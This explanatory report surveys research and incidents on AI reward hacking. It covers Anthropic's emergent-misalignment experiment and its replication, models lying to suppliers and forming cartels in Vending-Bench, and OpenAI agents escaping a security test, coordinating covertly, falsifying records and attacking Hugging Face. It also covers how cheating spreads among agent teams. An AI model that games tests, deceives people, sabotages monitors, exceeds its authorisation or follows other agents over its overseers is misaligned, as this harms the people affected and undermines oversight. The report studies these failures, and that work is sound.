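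According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changes behaviour, so readers cannot adjust the other results to account for it.

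### Anthropic's experiment on wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which presents evidence that models which cheat on coding tests might also be harmful elsewhere. Emergent misalignment means harmful behaviour that appears well outside the area in which a model was trained.

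The researchers started with a model trained to predict text and gave it information about three hacks: an object that counts as equal to everything, an early exit that signals success, and a file that changes the test report to "passed". In one version of the experiment they trained the model on invented documents, such as articles and blog posts, that described the hacks, and in the other they described the hacks in the prompt. Then they trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models, choosing tasks where the hacks worked. Supplying the information meant they didn't have to wait for the model to discover the hacks, but it also makes the experiment less like ordinary training.

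The model learned to hack. Throughout training, the researchers also gave it six tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, including questions about its goals and opportunities to disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The invented documents alone did not raise the rate of misbehaviour on these tests. The rate rose sharply when the model learned to hack, although no task had rewarded lying or sabotage.

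When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked the model to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about appearing well-behaved in order to hide other aims. The researchers then trained it on human approval with ordinary chat prompts. After this it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in more complex tasks, so someone who tested it only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

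Preventing the hacks stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, and so did safety training on more varied situations. As a third remedy, the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

The usual explanation is that the model has learned from human writing, in which people who cheat against instructions also tend to lie and cover their tracks. Rewarding forbidden cheating can strengthen that whole pattern of behaviour, because general dishonesty produces the rewarded action just as well as a narrow habit of ending programs early. When the prompt permits the hack, the same action counts as doing what the user asked, so the reward gives no special support to dishonesty. By this reasoning, the action matters less than what the model's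 training text associates with it in that context.

Rogero cautions that researchers do not have a good understanding of why the method works, and that others have found gaps in it. The method also leaves the original problem unsolved, because a model that passes tests by cheating with permission has not learned to write better software. Developers would still have to fix the tests.

### The British replication

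Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly because the model and the training tasks are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two models from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They kept the three hacks and wrote about 70,000 documents describing them, but used competitive programming problems as the training tasks.

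Hacking was easy to reproduce. When the prompt described the hacks and forbade them, all four models learned to use them under most settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Misbehaviour beyond the hacking itself was less consistent. After training with the documents, the Olmo models that hacked had average misbehaviour rates between 5.7% and 12.8% across the tests. Most of that came from the scenario about framing a colleague, where one run reached 65%, while rates on general questions stayed in single figures. To measure the hacking's contribution, Golechha and colleagues trained the same models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more after learning to hack. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because the version that could not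 hack also came to misbehave slightly more.

In two of the four models, the documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiments. A developer who saw only the final scores might therefore blame hacking for misbehaviour that the documents had caused. The British team also used a stricter definition of misbehaviour, after finding that the original scoring counted gibberish and confusion from small models as bad intent. This means the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

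Inoculation did not clearly work either. The smaller Olmo model learned to hack under every prompt the team tried, and prompts that permitted the hack were associated with the most misbehaviour in the scenarios about monitoring and framing a colleague. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because it comes from one model in a setting where misbehaviour was low to begin with, but it does not support the idea that permitting the hack in the prompt will protect every model.

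The difference has several possible explanations. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models, or models with a stronger sense of being a particular assistant, might generalise more from "doing something bad" to "being bad". A small model could also have memorised the only three hacks available without learning anything broader. For now, Anthropic's experiment and the replication together show that learning to hack can cause serious misbehaviour elsewhere, but does not always do so.

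### What the models can say about their own cheating

Older examples of reward hacking looked like failures of understanding. A well-known program for a boat-racing game circled collecting points and never finished the race, but it had no concept of a race. Current language models can describe in detail what a user wants. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics chip task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" in all ten trials. Explaining the intention more carefully cannot fix this kind of failure. This is consistent with the poor results of METR's added instructions.

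On some tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted. Among the models in Thaman's study that display their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often presenting the shortcut as sensible efficiency. For instance, an agent that invented performance figures for a model it had never trained reasoned that it should prioritise a valid submission because time was short. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour, so neither a confession nor an excuse establishes why it took the shortcut.

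Changing a model's circumstances and observing what it does gives better evidence. *Why do models task game*, an investigation published in August 2026, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro this way and found that its cheating depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points. A fixed habit of cheating would not vary this way. In one task, the model had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked, and to withdraw its work if it failed. The automatic check on speed and appearance was temporarily out of order.

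In one run the model noted this early on and decided to keep the charts unchanged anyway. It twice undid changes that altered them. Many steps later it submitted a version that took 143 milliseconds and matched the original in only 7.7% of the output, and its description of the work did not mention the change in appearance. The model had recognised the user's intention and acted on it for a long time, but abandoned it when honest work did not reach the target. Such behaviour was rare, occurring in 2 of 77 runs.

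Often the model's notes contained no such deliberation. When it misreported its work, they typically included nothing more incriminating than a remark that it would now summarise what it had done. This limits what a developer can learn by monitoring a model's reasoning. *Why do models task game* also found models that kept improving a program after the user had told them to stop, which looks more like a drive to complete tasks than a wish to deceive.

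Training may push models to satisfy the grader rather than the user. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, which gave o3 different beliefs about what its users and its grader preferred. When those preferences conflicted, the model mostly followed the grader's, and did so more as its training progressed. This goes further than CoinRun, where nobody could tell from the reward which aim the program had learned, but the result covers only one model.

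METR warns that punishing a coding agent whenever a second model catches it cheating rewards both honest work and the hacks that this monitor misses. In experiments at OpenAI, models under such pressure hid their intentions and kept hacking. METR would rather use the monitor to find the flaw in the test, and then fix the test.

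## AI agents told to make money from a vending machine

Profit is most of what a shop's owner wants, so it looks like a better measure for an agent running a shop than tests are for a coding agent, since tests check only part of what the user wants. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, measures profit in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. Many of the models it tested made money partly by lying to suppliers, withholding refunds or fixing prices with competitors.

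### The simulated year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers online, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or cheat, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over several runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result.

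In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each model separately.

The instructions tell the model, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance", and direct it to do whatever it takes to raise that balance. A real owner would take for granted that the agent should obey the law, pay the refunds it promises and tell suppliers the truth. An owner would also care about the following year, when cheated customers might stay away and the business might be fined for price fixing, but neither would affect the balance on the last day.

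### The models of 2026

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than the previous record of $5,478. Andon Labs, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, said the model did this by negotiating well, setting good prices and checking its notes to see which suppliers had been reliable.

It also cheated. Inc. reports that it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay. According to Claude World, the agent's review of the year listed "refund avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. It falsely told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got 40% off. In the arena, it organised a price-fixing cartel that, according to Futurism, raised the price of water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

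The table lists some of the models Andon Labs has tested since, roughly in order of release. The balances come from runs without competitors, but the conduct comes from runs both with and without them.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Much the same, and paid no refunds |
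| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and paid refunds, but took some part in cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten | Fixed prices, but no lies found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten | Fixed prices more often, lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels, paid almost no refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
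| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Small differences in balance mean little, because a model's results vary widely between runs. For example, the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is well within Andon Labs' margins of error. The descriptions of how the models behaved are even less precise, because they rely on what Andon Labs found in very long records.

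Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes Opus 4.8's low score mostly to poor business decisions rather than to its honesty. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine nearly empty, and in the arena it charged more than its competitors even after sales had stopped. It earned much more when Andon Labs had it reason less, perhaps because it then forgot less of what had happened earlier in the year.

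Honesty may partly explain why Opus 4.7, which invented competing quotes, paid suppliers about half as much as Opus 4.8 did. Lying clearly worked in some later negotiations too. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

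However, models that behave worse do not reliably earn more. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, while Opus 5.5 lied and earned less than Opus 4.7. A lie can save money on one order, but finding good suppliers and keeping the machine full matter more over a year.

### Price fixing in the arena

Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 without earning more than the best earlier models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to propose price fixing in five arena games, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then compared the two Claude models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally prone to price fixing, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of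 them were about coordination.

In July, Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing a TechCrunch article).

A small calculation shows why such agreements attract sellers and then break down. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest machine. Suppose 90 customers a day each buy one bottle, and split evenly between the machines when prices are equal.

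| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each competitor's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |
| All three charge $1.60 after a price war | $3.00 | $3.00 |

An owner who cared only about the balance would want the agent to join the cartel and then cheat on it. The cartel harms customers, and price fixing is illegal in the United States.

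The simulation did little to discourage it. The agents could report problems to a management address, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the TechCrunch article. Management always replied that it might or might not act, and it never stepped in. When Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it.

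TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors. It paid $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. It earned its record $11,182 in runs without competitors, so the record did not come from these tactics. According to TechFeed, Sol came first in the July arena round with about $7,400 and Opus 5 came second with about $7,000.

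### Instructions, training and belief

The instructions leave out what the owner would take for granted, which probably contributes to the misconduct. But they can't be the only cause, because models given much the same instructions behaved very differently. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 joined a cartel or tried to start one in each of its six arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 rejected the idea about thirty times. Measuring the effect of the wording would require running the same model with and without a sentence about obeying the law and telling the truth. In coding experiments by Zhong and colleagues, stricter wording nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short puzzles but had much less effect on larger tasks.

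Differences in training are the most natural explanation for the differences between models. Andon Labs thinks that models misbehave if their training rewarded it, and then find ways to justify what they do. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that it worked on the model's understanding of what users intend. OpenAI also designed a test after its agents attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This fits Astra's honesty in the vending business, but GPT-6 Sol, also from OpenAI, lied to suppliers. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell what made the difference.

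The models' belief that they are in a simulation may also affect their behaviour. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in one. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were "part of the simulation anyway". This would be a fair excuse if it were the real reason, since a simulated customer loses nothing. But in one run Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered it again as "market stabilization". Its written reasoning could therefore be an excuse for something it would have done anyway.

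The same belief can make a model more careful. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because the simulation might punish it, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was taking a test and remembered the research paper describing it. Fable 5.2 suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it came 12th. Its suspicions were partly right, because Andon Labs does include dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies in the test.

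A model that thinks it is in a simulated business game may treat lying as part of the game, but one that thinks the simulation is a test of its honesty has a reason to behave well. This may be why Fable 5.2 cheated much less in peralice's experiment when told that a task measured agent behaviour.

Awareness of being tested does not easily explain why Opus 5.5 rejected cartels and Opus 5 joined them. In Anthropic's behaviour tests, which cheema discusses, 36% of Opus 5.5's transcripts and 32% of Opus 5's showed signs that this awareness had influenced a choice. Those tests used other tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide to the vending business. It would be much more informative to run the same model twice, telling it once that its customers were real and once that they were simulated.

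### Training models to win customers and votes

One weakness of the comparisons between models is that each new version differs from the last in many ways. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, avoided this by testing the same models before and after training them to compete. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stick to the facts.

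For each product, the model wrote two pitches, with its reasoning before each. Twenty simulated customers, which were copies of GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to reproduce the winning pitch and the reasoning behind it. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Training minimises

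−log π(w | a) − λ × (sum over customers of log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)).

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, a is the product description, m₁ and m₂ are the two pitches, w is the winner with its reasoning, and tᵢ is customer i's comment. The simpler method sets λ to 0, which leaves only the first term, and text feedback sets λ to 1. Neither term depends on whether the pitch is true. The training rewards whatever the audience chooses, as with engagement on social media.

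After training, the models wrote messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The table shows the results for text feedback. A trained model as persuasive as the original would win 50% of comparisons with it.

| Task and model | Comparisons won | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
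| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou summarise their results in relative terms. On social media, they report that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For sales, they pair a 6.3% gain from the simpler method with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. With text feedback, Llama's gain was 5.9%, and the 14% rise amounts to three or four more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. For elections, they pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric. Each model's own figures in the table also show small gains in votes and more disinformation.

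The false claims were often small. One product description did not say what a watch case was made of, but the trained model advertised the case as silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. Such details can make a message more convincing, and the simulated audience had no way to check them. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might notice and penalise fabrications.

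They also repeated the experiment with customers and voters described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly less common. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

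Training a model to win can therefore make it less honest even when nobody rewards lying directly, but the effect varies with the model, the task and the audience. The training was light, with one pass through about a thousand examples per task. The experiment doesn't show that companies trained the vending models this way.

### Shops in the real world

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to generate profits. The model, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling things far too cheaply, especially tungsten cubes. According to Anthropic's report on the second phase, it also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

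Wells Fargo's bankers opened accounts their customers did not want because they feared for their jobs, whereas Claudius gave customers bargains its owner could not afford. Claudius failed mainly because it had poor judgement and was too willing to please, but the result was still far from what the owner intended. More capable models are harder to cheat, but they can also invent a convincing quote or organise a cartel.

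The second phase went better. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and revised the instructions. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that new tools and roles arrived at the same time, so it is unclear how much the newer models contributed.

Andon Labs wrote some of the missing conditions into the rules of a more recent test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents think up businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned unsolicited sales messages. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece on 30 November.

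All 15 businesses lost money. One that sold same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and another, called Santa Picked Up, made four and lost $177. Most new businesses would struggle to make a profit in 77 hours, so these losses are weak evidence of how the models would do over a year. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business, so an agent that did nothing and kept its $1,000 would have done better. The model spent little on advertising and refused to accept some websites' terms of service.

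## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. Many of them were stuck on impossible tasks in a security test. An agent scored zero on that test if it did nothing, and also if it correctly reported that its task was impossible. In Andon Labs' real-money test, by contrast, an agent that did nothing would have come first.

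OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so the account may be too favourable to the agents or make them look better organised than they were.

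### What OpenAI wanted, what it scored and what the agents expected

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. In each one, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters. The string has no value except as evidence that the agent can exploit the flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure this skill to decide which safeguards a model needed.

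OpenAI's scorer checked only the string, but the instructions told agents that they would fail if they used any method other than the assigned flaw. Some agents also found ExploitGym's paper and code online, which describe a second check on how an agent got its answer. The agents therefore assumed in their written reasoning that the second check was in place, and acted accordingly, although OpenAI had not built it into its own version.

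| What the agent does | Did OpenAI want this? | Actual scorer | Scorer the agents expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the string by using the assigned flaw | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Works out the string from published material | No | Pass | Fail |
| Works it out, then fakes evidence of using the flaw | No | Pass | Pass, if the fake is convincing |
| Reports that the task is impossible | Yes, if it is true | Fail | Fail |

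Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had a cheat that let them work out the correct string for any task. They could have submitted these strings for full marks, but many spent days looking for a way to fool the second check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions. Either way, the attack could not raise their scores, because most of them already had an answer that would pass.

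The threat of a stricter check seems to have made the cheating more elaborate but no rarer. Such a threat can deter an agent that can pass honestly, but an agent given an impossible task can only fail or find a better cheat. If the agents had known how lax the scorer was, they might have cheated quietly in the first few hours, and OpenAI would have recorded an inflated measure of their skill.

That may already have been happening. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. ExploitGym's creators estimate that on roughly 30 to 40% of the targets, which would be at least 269 tasks, an agent cannot succeed with the assigned flaw. If they are right, OpenAI's models had correctly answered at least 71 of these tasks, presumably by some other method, and the scorer had counted the answers as successes.

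### From a missing file to 70,000 messages

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but in May, during training, they began to communicate through an internal service that supplied them with software. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a file it cannot reach |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team sees signs of this and of the messages |
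| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test whose agents are using a message board. They let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic brings down the software service. OpenAI repairs it, which happens to erase the board, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 10–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 take part before Hugging Face shuts them out |
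| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts an investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and says so publicly |

More than seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert of 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signs. According to the technical report, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see its importance, although on-call staff had come across it a week earlier.

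The agents moved much faster. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. At Hugging Face, they went from running commands on one machine to controlling parts of several computer clusters in under 13 hours. Unlike the selling program of 2010, which also outpaced its supervisors but could only follow its rule, these agents tried new routes when one failed.

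OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never joined the board. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on it for some time before the attack, and over 90% of those took part.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", and added, "Yet goal solution." Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually joined because they expected the board's research into cheating to be useful to them all and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

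Some agents risked their own score for this. Several volunteered to shut down the software they were supposed to attack, to test whether an easier version the agents had made would load in its place. If it did not, they would almost certainly fail their own task. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that were near the end of their computing budget and argued that these had little to lose. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own task and were looking for whatever might help the group, an aim that neither OpenAI nor the scorer had set.

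One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, writing that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

Other agents refused. One called the board's activity "clearly unethical" and left. When an agent suggested writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea because the message would go to a real person. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These objections sometimes stopped a particular step, but they did not stop the attack.

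At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all apparently small tests. The agents always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a falsified record would also mislead a person reading it. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed more skilful alterations. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the records its graders and monitors use.

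### OpenAI's four causes and the evidence from training

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident. The agents gamed their test, as coding agents working alone also do. They persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

The evidence on persistence is strong. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. They had no accepted way to give up, so when a task was impossible, they spent the extra time on increasingly risky ideas.

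About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Both abilities are useful when a programmer gives an agent a long job. OpenAI thinks the secret messages began as a side effect of this training, when agents that had learned to benefit from official channels started looking for other agents where no channel existed.

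OpenAI then reviewed records from the model's training and found that rewards had reinforced this sort of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no control for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned a reward. In both tasks the grader checked only the result, as the ExploitGym scorer did.

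During one of the training runs behind the model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model might also find more ways to misbehave as it becomes more capable. OpenAI had no otherwise identical model trained without these rewards for comparison.

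Anthropic ran an experiment closer to that comparison, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It trained one of its larger models on 80 real tasks that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable, then put the model into simulations based partly on the OpenAI incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other simulated systems. Neither the same model without this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree. So rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, though the experiment used a much higher concentration of faulty tasks than ordinary training would.

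Missing safeguards also made the attack easier. OpenAI had left out the instructions and control software that its customers' models run with. In a test it built afterwards, adding them could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it made this estimate after studying the incident, and an attack is easier to detect once its details are known.

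### How one accepted cheat spreads

The incident cannot show how much the messages mattered, because the agents on the board also had unusually hard tasks and a lot of time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the effect of other agents' cheating directly, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. (An agent that worked in several rounds counts once for each.)

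Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench, a set by Zhong and colleagues in which one of the tests for each problem expects a wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain why if it could not finish. These agents therefore had a permitted way to stop without finishing, which OpenAI's agents lacked.

Agents in teams could also open a file that listed their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check marked code as "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, so the check accepted only cheats. In many experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the file and varied one thing at a time, such as the label, to isolate its effect.

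The table gives results from several experiments with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

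The difference between 4% and 94% comes from teams working freely, so some of it could be due to problems that made all agents more likely to cheat. A later experiment with planted cheats shows that this can't be the whole explanation. With one accepted cheat in the file, 96% of Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when there was none. For GPT-4.1 the shares were 86% and 9%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra they were 58% and 17%.

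Luna's starting rate of 44% is high because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated. The agents could learn from the sentence what the check would accept, although it did not permit cheating and the rule against cheating was still there.

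An accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and gives them working code to learn from. Rejecting the cheat removes the sign of approval but leaves the code, which probably explains why rejection gave so little protection. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown those cheats went on to cheat. Most agents also copied a cheat that the automatic check had marked as rejected.

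Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. But in another study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of companies could change with the model version or the task.

These results imply that tests of single agents can badly underestimate what a team will do. Suppose each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and that in the second round, 94% of the agents that saw another agent cheat also cheat, compared with 4% of those that didn't.

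| Teammates whose work an agent sees | Chance that at least one cheats first | Agent's chance of cheating in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 22% |
| 15 | 66% | 64% |
| 63 | 99% | 93% |

The calculation assumes that everyone sees everyone else's work and that the check accepts every cheat. Vaid's largest experiment was less extreme, with 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A single cheater can lead others to cheat, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

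The habit of cheating also does not always last. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it had not.

### Objections and when they work

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat. A message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule cut this to 18. In another experiment, a second warning removed nearly all the cheating that remained after the first. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Placement also mattered, as a note in the file of submissions had almost no effect.

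Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 research agents, which Paglieri and colleagues describe in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026). One cheat cleared 34 problems in 27 minutes, while about a quarter of the agents objected. According to Vaid, the objectors had no tools to stop the spread. They also had no way to reverse a result that the system had accepted.

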